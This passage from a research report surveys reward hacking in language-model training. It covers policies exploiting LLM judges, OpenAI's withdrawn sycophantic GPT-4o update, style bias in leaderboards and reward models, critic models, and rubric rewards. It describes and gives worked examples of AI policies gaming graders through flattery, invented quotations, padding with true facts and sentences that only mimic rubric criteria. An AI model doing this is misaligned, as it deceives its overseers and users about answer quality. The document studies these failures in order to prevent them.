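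The speed of hacking also counts against the capability-gap explanation, though less firmly. The 3B judge was 6.3 times the size of the 0.5B policy, and the 7B judge was 4.9 times the size of the 1.5B policy. If the capability gap determined the speed, the 0.5B policy should have taken at least as long to hack its judge. Instead, the 3B judge reached a value of 0.5 after about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the 7B judge. But 12 pairings are too few to separate the explanations statistically, and the only judge smaller than its policy was about as good at the problems as the policy was. In a Google DeepMind debate experiment that Wang cites, a policy trained without an opponent did hack its judge faster when the researchers weakened the judge.

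### Which loopholes training finds

A judge can have many weaknesses, and a policy will not exploit them all. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, show that a simple calculation can predict which comes first. Training can reinforce a bad pattern only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it. They call the product of the two rates the pattern's exposure:

exposure = how often the policy writes the pattern × how often the judge accepts it

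Suppose the policy writes 256 answers at each training step. If it uses one pattern in 4% of its answers and the judge accepts that pattern half the time, the policy earns about 5 rewards per step from it (256 × 0.04 × 0.5). If it uses a second pattern in only 0.3% of its answers and the judge accepts that one 90% of the time, it earns about 0.7. The policy should exploit the first pattern sooner, even though the judge is more easily fooled by the second.

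Lyu and colleagues studied 14 crude patterns in answers to mathematics problems, such as a bare statement that the answer is correct or a single punctuation mark. Their judges accepted some of these despite being given the correct answer. The starting policy almost never wrote the patterns, so the researchers first trained it on data in which each pattern replaced between 0.3% and 4% of the examples. They then ran reinforcement learning 36 times, using seven judges in total. The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the runs, and in each of these the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified that pattern in only 6 of the 12 runs, and the policy's own tendency to write each pattern identified it in 2.

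All of this exploitation happened on hard problems. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each answer with others to the same problem, so a reward is worth more when few of them earn one. In groups of eight, with q as the share of answers that the judge accepts, a rewarded answer gets an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

This is about 1.9 at q = 0.2, which is typical of the hard problems, and about 0.7 at q = 0.64, which is typical of the easy ones. An accepted trick therefore moves the policy more than twice as far on a hard problem as on an easy one.

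When the researchers made the judge reject the pattern that had won before, another pattern took over, and exploitation began only 10 steps later than it had originally in one run and 20 steps later in the other. Exposure does not predict what happens after the first exploit, because a pattern the judge accepts more often can later replace the first one.

The patterns were artificial, and the policy never exploited them without the preparatory training. Fluent mistakes, however, occur without such training. At the start of Wang's training with the 1.5B judge, about 78% of the 0.5B policy's sampled answers were wrong and the judge accepted about 45% of the wrong ones, so roughly a third of all its answers were accepted errors. Because a policy already produces ordinary plausible errors, they should be among the first things it learns to exploit when its judge cannot detect them.

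### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

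The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the company also said that its changes had weakened its primary reward signal, and that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Because users rate replies to their own prompts, this reward encourages sycophancy.

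The checks before release relied partly on the same kind of approval. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that offline evaluations missed the problem and that OpenAI had not told its testers to look for sycophancy. Some testers said the model seemed slightly "off", but OpenAI released it because users had responded well in A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on separate groups. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model will score better in such tests.

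The case is weaker evidence than the experiments in some respects. OpenAI was diagnosing its own product after the fact, and it changed several things in the same update, so the contribution of the thumbs data is uncertain. The case also concerns sycophancy and includes no figures on whether factual answers became less correct. But the feedback came from ordinary users, and OpenAI had considered the reward useful enough to add to its main product.

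## Removing style from preference data and reward models

If graders reward length or confidence, a developer can try to measure the effect and subtract it. In the scoring model r = a × correctness + b × polish, this means bringing b close to zero. The correction doesn't raise a, so it doesn't help graders tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Holding style fixed in a ranking

The website Chatbot Arena, which now goes by the name Arena, turns its visitors' votes into a ranking of models with the Bradley-Terry formula. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how LMSYS, the group that ran the site at the time, added "style control" to that formula:

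P(A beats B) = σ(β(A) − β(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Each β is the strength of a model. Each z is a difference in style between the two answers, and γ is the weight voters give to it. The four style features are length in tokens and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. For each feature, LMSYS divides the difference between the two answers by their sum, then rescales the result so that the weights are comparable. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. A logistic regression estimates the strengths and weights together, and the ranking uses only the strengths.

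A small example shows how a lead can shrink. Suppose models A and B meet in 1,000 votes. In 800 of them A gives the longer answer, and A wins 65% of those. In the other 200 B gives the longer answer, and A wins only 45%. Overall, A wins 61%. If z is 1 when A's answer is longer and −1 when B's is, the regression has to satisfy two equations:

β(A) − β(B) + γ = ln(0.65 / 0.35) ≈ 0.62

β(A) − β(B) − γ = ln(0.45 / 0.55) ≈ −0.20

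The difference in strength is then about 0.21 and the weight of length about 0.41. If the answers were equally long, A would win only about 55% of the votes. On the usual rating scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, A's lead falls from 78 points to 36.

In the real votes, length had a weight of 0.249 and the other three features had weights between 0.019 and 0.031. One unit of the rescaled length difference therefore raised the chance of winning an even match from 50% to 56%. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the weight of lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because long answers tend to contain more lists. The table shows how some models moved.

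| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, later added emoji and emotional tone. Voters preferred cheerful answers to neutral ones, but the weights for tone were small (0.029 for very positive answers, compared with 0.238 for length).

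Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company added two more terms to the formula in May 2026, after it began collecting votes in the middle of ordinary chats. One corrects for a preference for the answer on the left, and the other for an advantage that models had when a model from the same developer had written the earlier replies. For search, however, Arena made the ranking without style control the default in August 2025, because style affected votes on search answers differently.

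The weights also vary between groups of voters. In *RSI Arena* (2026), a small study with 795 votes, lists (0.29) and bold text (0.22) had larger weights than length (0.17). *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) examined votes on Compar:IA, an arena that the French government supports, and found that bold text and varied vocabulary had the most stable links with winning. A developer who copied the weights from one site to another could overcorrect for one feature and undercorrect for another.

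### Whether the corrected ranking is closer to the truth

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) applied the same idea to an LLM judge. It fitted a regression to the judge's preferences and used it to predict what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been equally long. This raised the correlation between the judge's ranking of models and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. But Chatbot Arena did not yet control for style, so its ranking also reflected human voters' preference for long answers. The gain suggests that the judge had favored length even more than people did, but it is little evidence about correctness.

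RSI Arena allows a more direct comparison, because its ratings can be checked against the models' progress on benchmarks. Style control narrowed the gap between the highest- and lowest-rated models from 365 points to 208, but the correlation between ratings and progress hardly changed (0.73 before and 0.72 after). Ten models are too few to detect a small improvement.

One possible reason is that length and quality can have a common cause, a problem that LMSYS acknowledges. A model that explains its reasoning step by step will write longer answers and may also get more of them right. If that is why model A wrote longer answers in the example, it deserved part of the 42 points it lost. The votes would look the same whether or not it deserved them, so more votes of this kind can't settle the question. LMSYS proposed randomised trials that deliberately vary length.

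Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that controls for length, formatting and loading time. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Controlling for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth. Users also preferred answers that took longer to load, and Scale AI suspects that they saw the wait as a sign of careful thought.

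When Scale AI controlled for loading time alone, Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking fell from second place to seventh. With all three controls, it came third. Extended thinking takes time, and in Scale AI's data it helped on difficult prompts. If slow answers win partly because they are better, controlling for loading time also removes some of the benefit of thinking.

### Changing what the reward model learns

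A corrected leaderboard affects training only if developers use it to choose models. To change the training signal itself, they have to correct the reward model. *Patterning in Practice* cites measurements showing that graders chose the longer response in 56–63% of the pairs in open preference datasets. In reward models trained on such data, this mild imbalance became a strong link between length and reward.

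*ODIN* (2024) gives the reward model two outputs, both trained on the same human preferences. The training loss pushes whatever depends on length into a length output and whatever else predicts preference into a quality output. Developers then discard the length output and use the quality output as the reward. The method needs no new data, but it can separate out only a feature that someone has named and measured, so a preference for confident wording would stay in the quality output.

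*RRM* (2024) does not require a list of features. It adds training pairs in which a response to the actual prompt is labeled as better than a random response to another prompt. If the off-topic response has headings and bullet points and the relevant one is plain, a reward model that relies on formatting will get the pair wrong, so training discourages that reliance. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also found this kind of added data effective. However, the added pairs mainly teach the reward model to check whether a response fits the prompt, and an answer about open-access journals can pass that check even if its statistics about them are invented.

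Crome, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), comes closer to teaching correctness. A language model rewrites responses to make them better or worse in a respect that should matter, such as accuracy, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. Other pairs differ only in features that should not matter, and the reward model learns to treat them as ties. Crome thus uses minimal pairs as training data. Its weak point is the language model that writes the pairs. If that model makes a response less accurate by inserting an obvious mistake, the reward model learns to spot obvious mistakes, but training a policy tends to produce plausible ones.

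Developers can also correct a finished reward model. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses linear probes to find a direction in the model's activations that tracks a feature, then subtracts its contribution to the score. In an older reward model that strongly favoured length, this cut the correlation between length and reward from 0.61 to 0.07.

### Tests in which style and correctness conflict

In the hard pairs of RM-Bench, the incorrect response has the richer style. *RM-Bench* (2024), which introduced the test, evaluated nearly 40 reward models and found that even the best struggled to beat chance on these pairs. According to *RM-R1* (2025), 757 of the test's 1,327 items are maths or code, so most of the test can use answers that are clearly right or wrong.

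*Patterning in Practice* tests a way of reweighting existing preference data. The researchers trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B and estimated, for each training pair, how giving it more weight would change the model's errors on the easy, normal and hard pairs of RM-Bench. They then retrained the model with weights calculated to make it worse on easy pairs and better on hard ones. A finer version of the method set separate targets for five kinds of prompt.

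| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Reweighted, 3 targets | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Reweighted, 15 targets | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

With three targets, the gap between easy and hard pairs shrank from 45 points to 17, so style had much less influence and plain answers were at less of a disadvantage. But the reward model didn't get better at telling right from wrong. Its accuracy on the normal pairs, where both responses have the same style, stayed at about 70%. Scores fell slightly on RewardBench 2, which is the more independent test because the researchers used RM-Bench to choose the weights.

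The three-target version also did much worse on prompts in the safety category that a model should answer rather than refuse. The researchers traced most of this to a small group of training pairs. They responded with the finer targets, which reduced the gain on hard pairs. SteerRM, a method that adjusts a reward model's internal features without retraining it, has a similar tradeoff. The best result in its main configuration was a gain of 10.3 points on hard pairs, with a loss of 5.5 on easy ones.

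Collecting more data appears to work better than any of these repairs, but it takes far more resources. *Patterning in Practice* reports that the reward models most resistant to length and formatting bias on RM-Bench were a series whose developers selected 26 million preference pairs from a pool of 40 million.

### When a correction removes too much

A length correction estimated on one kind of question can make the reward less accurate on another. Suppose graders give 0.3 points too many for every 100 tokens in casual chat but show no such bias when they grade proofs. A complete, correct proof takes 600 tokens and scores 1 point for correctness, while a flawed shortcut takes 200 tokens and scores 0. Subtracting 0.3 points per 100 tokens removes the bias in chat, but it lowers the proof's score to 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 and the shortcut's to −0.6, so the reward favours the wrong answer.

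In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested a published method that estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts the trend. They applied it to five reward models. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. That figure pools all the prompts, but best-of-n selection compares only answers to the same prompt. Among answers to the same prompt, four of the five reward models now favoured shorter ones, and for three of them the new bias was larger than the old one. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, all five favoured longer answers after the correction. With one reward model, the accuracy of best-of-n selection on those problems fell by 3.6 points.

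Tone raises the same problem, because whether it is only a matter of style depends on the request. Chen and colleagues found that very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, and they suggest that some users had asked the model to "roast" them. A user who asks for that wants a harsh answer.

### When training exploits the next feature

After one reward for polish is removed, the policy can still learn to exploit another, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. To demonstrate it, they trained Llama 3.2 3B with reinforcement learning and subtracted a fixed number of points from the reward for every 100 tokens. At the strongest setting, the average answer shortened from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, but accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, fell from 56% to 41%.

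The model's average stated confidence also rose from 0.80 to 0.84. That confidence became less informative, as the chance that a correct answer carried a higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%. Training without the length penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. A likely mechanism is that the policy saves tokens by dropping caveats, and Lamparth and colleagues note that reward models treat the lack of hedging as confidence. The experiment does not establish that the added confidence caused the loss of accuracy, since shorter answers may have hurt accuracy in other ways.

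The reward model in this experiment came from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, which its developers had already trained to resist length bias, so the penalty may have had little bias left to remove. The result is therefore best read as a warning against adding a penalty without first measuring the bias on the policy's own answers.

Penalizing length could also push a model toward sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to people who had described a personal conflict on Reddit and whom other users had judged to be at fault. After adjusting for the model and the prompt, responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty would favor them. In the training experiment, though, the penalty did not significantly change how often the model gave way to a user.

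Ordinary benchmarks for reward models cannot detect such shifts. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a correction that works from one that moves the problem elsewhere or lowers quality, even if the scorer knows the true quality of every answer. Their proof holds the reward model and test answers fixed and varies only the policy that developers then train. For instance, a policy that hedges often can save tokens by dropping its hedges, while one that never hedges can save them only in other ways. RM-Bench is a fixed set of answers, so this limit applies to the gains in the table above.

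As a remedy, they propose optimising a policy against the corrected reward, at least by best-of-n, and then measuring both its correctness and the features the correction did not target. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found none that reported all of this. Twelve reported a better policy but did not track what else had changed, and none measured confidence in the optimised policy's answers.

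### Making confident mistakes costly

Confidence can be handled differently from length, because there is a right amount of it. A model that is right 30% of the time on some kind of question should sound 30% sure. Instead of ignoring confidence, a reward can charge for confidence that turns out to be misplaced. The Brier score, a standard measure for weather and other forecasts, provides a simple penalty:

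penalty = w × (p − c)²

Here p is the model's stated confidence, c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and w sets the size of the penalty. If the model is right with probability q, the average penalty is w × [(p − q)² + q(1 − q)]. This is smallest when p = q, so if nothing else affects the reward, the model does best by stating its actual probability of being right.

A grader who likes assertive answers changes the result. Suppose the grader adds b points for each unit of stated confidence. The policy then does best by stating

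p = q + b / (2w)

With b = 1 and w = 1, a model that is right 30% of the time will output a confidence of 80%. Raising w to 5 lowers this to 40%. The penalty therefore reduces the reward for assertiveness but does not eliminate it, and a developer has to know roughly how large b is to choose w.

The larger difficulty is obtaining c. For questions with an answer key, a program can supply it, but then a developer could also reward correctness directly. When only a grader's verdict is available, the penalty trains the model to predict that verdict. In Zhou's experiment with school mathematics, the judge initially approved 72% of the answers, although only about a fifth were right. Confidence trained on those verdicts would settle near 72%, so it would be calibrated to the chance of approval rather than the chance of being correct.

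The formula also covers only confidence that the model states as a number. A model could report 30% and still surround its answer with authoritative quotations. The linear probes in *One Bias After Another* include directions for confidence and uncertainty, which could also detect some confident or hesitant wording. But subtracting those directions makes the reward indifferent to confidence, even though readers benefit when a model sounds surer of its correct answers than of its wrong ones.

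### Persuasion that no feature count captures

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) targets five kinds of style bias. Four are measured by counting characters, line breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers, and the fifth concerns overlapping words. A program can measure all five with little computation, which helps explain why most corrections target such features.

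Correcting for length, formatting and tone can miss selective evidence. Suppose ten trials tested a drug and only three found a benefit. An answer that recommends the drug and accurately describes those three trials contains no false sentences, and it can have the same length, formatting and tone as an answer that describes all ten. Distinguishing the two answers would require information about the seven trials that the first one omits.

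A developer could ask a language model to label subtler features, as Chen and colleagues did when they used Gemini 2.0 Flash to classify tone. Labels for fallacies or slanted selection of evidence would be much less reliable than labels for tone, and their errors would carry over into the correction. The same would happen with the belief-driven rhetoric scores that Zahraei and colleagues found.

Adversarial training does not need a list. It searches for answers that exploit the reward model and adds them to the training data as bad examples. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* reports that this made reward models harder to hack and improved the policies trained on them. It also notes that the older approach of combining several reward models had slowed reward hacking but not prevented it. However, the search can only help with answers that can be identified as bad during training, and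 identifying an invented quotation requires looking for the original.

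## Helping the grader check claims

To catch an invented quotation, a grader needs the original text and a reason to look at it, and an assistant can supply both. Suppose a second model had read the answer about open-access journals and told the evaluator that the economic study it quotes is not in the article. The evaluator, who had the article, could have searched it for the study's name in seconds. If the search found nothing, the evaluator would know that the quotation was false without trusting the assistant.

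Suppose the assistant had instead written that the answer is wrong because most economists disagree with it. The grader cannot check that in three minutes and has to weigh one model's confident statement against another's. This moves the persuasion problem from the answer to the assistant, and the verdict improves only if the assistant is right more often than the grader would have been alone.

### Critics that point out flaws

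A critic is a model that reads a question and an answer and describes the answer's flaws. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues gave labellers eight model-written critiques of a summary and asked them to list every flaw they could find. With the critiques, labellers listed about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time.

Labellers might have listed more flaws only because they believed whatever the critic wrote. To test this, the researchers had people write misleading summaries and record the flaw they had hidden in each. Labellers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without them. The summary writers judged that 71% of the flaws labellers listed with critiques were valid, compared with 73% without. So the critiques had not made labellers noticeably more gullible, although labellers who had them still missed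 more than half of the hidden flaws.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a later OpenAI critic that reviews computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and recorded their changes. They then ranked several critiques of each altered program, and the team trained CriticGPT on those rankings with RLHF. A critic trained this way can also be rewarded for persuading its grader, but here the grader knew about at least one real bug and could check whether the critique mentioned it. Critics trained only on unaltered programs did much worse.

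CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors who spent a median of 50 minutes on each review. But it also reported bugs that did not exist and complained about trivia more often than people did. The two tendencies went together, because a critique with more claims is more likely to include both the real bug and a false one. McAleese and colleagues could move along this trade-off by generating many critiques and selecting the one with the highest value of

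reward model score + c × number of passages criticised

A larger c produces longer critiques, which catch more bugs and raise more false alarms. The researchers did not know which setting would be best for training.

How aggressive a critic should be depends partly on whether graders check its objections. Suppose 300 of 1,000 answers are wrong. A cautious critic objects to 60% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones, while an aggressive critic objects to 90% of the wrong answers and 40% of the right ones. Some graders reject every answer the critic objects to. Others check each objection, confirming 90% of the justified ones and dismissing 90% of the unjustified ones.

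| Critic | Objections to read | Wrong answers rejected on trust | Right answers rejected on trust | Wrong answers rejected after checking | Right answers rejected after checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 215 | 180 | 35 | 162 | 4 |
| Aggressive | 550 | 270 | 280 | 243 | 28 |

Graders who trust the aggressive critic reject more right answers than wrong ones. By checking its objections, they can catch 81 more wrong answers than with the cautious critic, but they also reject 24 more right ones and have to read more than twice as many objections. In the CriticGPT experiments, contractors who could edit or delete the critic's comments produced critiques with about as many real bugs as the critic alone and fewer invented ones.

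McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that one labeller had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second reviewers without critiques gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. Some of that difference may be due to persuasion, since the reviewers had read the critic's argument and there was no answer key. The researchers did not train a new model on the corrected ratings, and they warn that a critic could introduce consistent biases.

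### Judges that check a critic and judges that repeat it

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether it matters that a judge checks a critic. A strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution to a problem. A second copy, the critic, decided whether it agreed and explained why. After two rounds of speeches, a weaker judge from the same developer decided whether the solution was correct. The judge could see the whole problem, so the critic had no hidden evidence to reveal. The baseline was open consultancy, in which the proposer defended its solution and no critic replied.

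The problems were 976 programming tasks with test cases and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2 with exact answers. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. They also reviewed transcripts to see whether judges had worked through the solution themselves. The table gives this verification rate for correct verdicts.

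| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from adding a critic | Verification without a critic | Verification with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
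| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

In the three successful pairings, the critic reduced the false positive rate by 7 to 10 points and hardly changed how often judges rejected correct solutions. The critic could give the judge something specific to test, such as an input that makes the program fail. Replacing the critic with a second consultant did not produce the same gain on the programming tasks, so the extra computation does not explain the improvement.

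In the two failed pairings, judges checked less after a critic had spoken. The drop was larger when the critic made only an opening statement. Verification then fell from 67% with the solution alone to 16% for gpt-oss, and from 61% to 25% for the smaller Qwen judge. These judges summarised the disagreement between the two models and picked a side.

Elasky and colleagues also found that the critics in these two pairings were about equal to a judge that saw only the solution at classifying solutions as right or wrong. In the three successful pairings, the critic was clearly better than that judge. The strong model was better at checking solutions than at producing them in all five pairings, so this more familiar comparison did not predict where critics would help.

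Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps when it classifies answers better than the judge does and the judge verifies its claims. In each of the five pairings, both conditions held or both failed, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. The size of the gain also depends on the prompt. With a simpler one, it was 7.3 points for the larger Qwen pairing.

Rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the critic's opening agreed 94–99% of the time with judges who saw the full exchange. A developer who needs one verdict per answer could therefore use a single critique and skip the later speeches.

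The successful judges may not have relied on their own checks. Their macro-F1 was within 3 points of the critic's, as it would be if they had copied the critic's opinion. In a later analysis, the larger Qwen judge's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Critics tend to err on harder problems, which explains some of the drop, but the researchers suspect that judges often accept the critic's opinion without checking it. The judge and critic also came from the same developer, so they may share blind spots.

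The team later added competition mathematics, where the proposer's advocacy made the judges perform worse. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the solution, 0.682 after the proposer had defended it, and 0.746 when a critic also took part, so the critic undid most of the harm from one-sided persuasion. The larger Qwen judge scored 0.641, 0.535 and 0.690 in the same three conditions, so for that pairing adding the critic improved on judging the solution alone.

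One reader objected that macro-F1 favours judges that split their verdicts more evenly between right and wrong. The team recalculated the results with balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on correct solutions and the accuracy on wrong ones, and still found gains of 13 to 14 points in the three successful pairings. The reader also objected that the set-up is less like adversarial debate than like a scaffolded grader, a judge with an extra checking step. The team agreed that it is not adversarial. The critic may agree with the proposer, and neither was trained to win. The results therefore apply to a critic that gives its honest assessment, and a critic trained to win might learn to raise objections that only sound good.

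### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge can reject a wrong answer without having found the mistake. Detecting this requires examples with the actual error recorded. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five such datasets, covering subjects including medicine, mathematics, science, programming and law. Experts marked errors in long solutions or wrote flawed solutions themselves. A model has to classify a solution as correct or flawed, then identify the flaw.

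Some models were good at telling correct solutions from flawed ones but poor at naming the error. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o did about as well as Claude Opus 4 at the first task but worse at the second. The hardest test used arguments that reached the right verdict on a program with faulty reasoning. The best model found the fault 40% of the time. Individual human experts matched the recorded explanation of the fault only 26% of the time, so some of the difficulty may come from disagreement about what the fault was.

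If developers train a critic by rewarding only correct verdicts, it earns the full reward even when it rejects a faulty program because of an imaginary bug. Recorded errors let developers reward the critic for finding the real bug.

Researchers have begun to use the same method to evaluate AI peer review. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) introduces a benchmark with inserted errors, because comparing AI reviews with human ones measures only how similar they are. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tests two models on manuscripts from one venue and concludes that the models may be useful for generating comments but not for scoring papers. It recommends prompts that tell the model to verify claims, as an easy but incomplete improvement.

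### Explanations and evidence for human graders

Many AI assistants give a verdict and explain it, which makes it easy for people to accept the verdict without checking. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) measured this with 80 crowd workers in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. Each worker judged 20 claims, half of them false, that other people had written to be hard to verify. Some workers saw only the claim. Others also saw ten Wikipedia passages, or an explanation in which ChatGPT said whether the claim was true.

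| What workers saw | All claims | ChatGPT's verdict was right | ChatGPT's verdict was wrong | Time per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% | not compared |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.5 minutes |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.0 minute |

Workers were about as accurate overall with explanations as with passages, and explanations saved time. But when an explanation was wrong, workers were less accurate than with no help. They often said an explanation looked convincing because it quoted the passages, even when the quotations or reasoning were wrong.

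Explanations could do more harm in preference training than the overall figures indicate, because workers who read the same wrong explanation will tend to make the same mistake. Adding more workers would not average out that error.

Si and colleagues also gave some workers two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false. These workers relied less on wrong explanations, but they were no more accurate than workers who saw only the passages. Workers who saw the passages and a single explanation also did no better than those who saw only the passages.

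*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up at Google DeepMind, tested which parts of an assistant's output cause the problem. It used 1,918 sentences from answers by the Gemini models. The AI fact-checker splits a sentence into claims, searches the web for evidence on each, selects quotations, reasons about them and gives a rating. It rated 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of unassisted people.

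On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker had the lowest confidence, people were right 71.3% of the time and the fact-checker 60.5%. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When the researchers then showed people the fact-checker's ratings, confidence and explanations, people relied on it too much. Showing only its search results and quotations helped when the fact-checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong, and overall accuracy rose to 91.3%.

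As people gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and help that pushed them towards a verdict made them less accurate. A developer who tests an assistant on new labellers may therefore need to retest it a few months later.

Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments, including one by Bansal and colleagues from 2021, in which confidence scores and explanations failed to teach people when to trust a model and sometimes made them trust it too much. But in the experiment that *Show me the evidence* (2026) describes, people who read explanations followed wrong advice no more than people who got none. Those explanations extracted relevant parts of the evidence and related them to the verdict. *Show me the evidence* also warns that cherry-picked evidence could be very persuasive, as with the three favourable drug trials out of ten in the earlier example.

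### Splitting a paragraph into claims

Claim-by-claim checking applies the same idea to a whole answer. Suppose someone asks whether a city's new speed limit has worked, and a model replies:

"The 20 mph limit has clearly been a success. Collisions fell from 250 in 2023 to 200 in 2024, a drop of 25%. As the council's own safety report puts it, 'slower streets have saved lives'. The limit caused this improvement, and the city should extend it to every road."

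The paragraph reads well, and a hurried grader might approve it as a whole. Splitting it up gives the grader smaller questions.

| Claim | How to check it | Result in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions fell from 250 to 200 | Look up the police figures | True |
| That is a drop of 25% | Divide 50 by 250 | False, it is 20% |
| The safety report contains the quotation | Search the report | False, it does not |
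| The limit caused the fall | Compare with similar roads where the limit did not change | Unsupported |
| The city should extend the limit | Weigh the benefits against costs and delays | A judgement, not a fact |

The confident tone does not affect splitting the paragraph into claims or searching. A program could do both, and different people could check different claims. The causal claim matters most. Splitting the paragraph does not make that claim easier to settle, but the grader has to write something next to it, which makes it harder to overlook.

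If the reward is the share of factual claims that are true, the score here is 25%, because one of the four claims holds up. The policy can raise its score to 13/16, or 81%, by adding twelve accurate facts about the city's roads while keeping the invented quotation and the unsupported conclusion. A developer could prevent this by giving more weight to claims that the conclusion depends on, but someone has to decide which claims those are.

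### Rubrics and checklists as rewards

A checklist of yes-or-no questions, or a rubric with a weight for each item, makes that decision in advance. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual formula. An LLM judge decides whether each criterion holds, and the reward is

(weights of desired features present + weights of undesired features absent) / total weight

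A rubric for the speed-limit question might give 3 points for stating the collision figures, 4 for comparing them with roads where the limit stayed the same, 2 for discussing costs and 1 for containing no false statements. The paragraph above earns 3 points out of 10. A developer can see which points it lost, which a single score for overall quality would not show. A policy also gets partial credit for improving one part of an answer.

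The policy could add, "Even compared with roads where the limit did not change, these results are encouraging." This sentence mentions a comparison without making one. A careless judge might accept it and award another 4 points, raising the reward from 0.3 to 0.7.

Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges make this kind of mistake and that training exploits it. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, using either GPT-4o mini or the more accurate gpt-oss-120b as the judge. A panel of three stronger models then graded the same answers with the same rubrics. At regular checkpoints, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to accept and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

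With GPT-4o mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With gpt-oss-120b, it did not rise, staying between 15% and 28%. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weaker judge improved until step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger judge kept improving.

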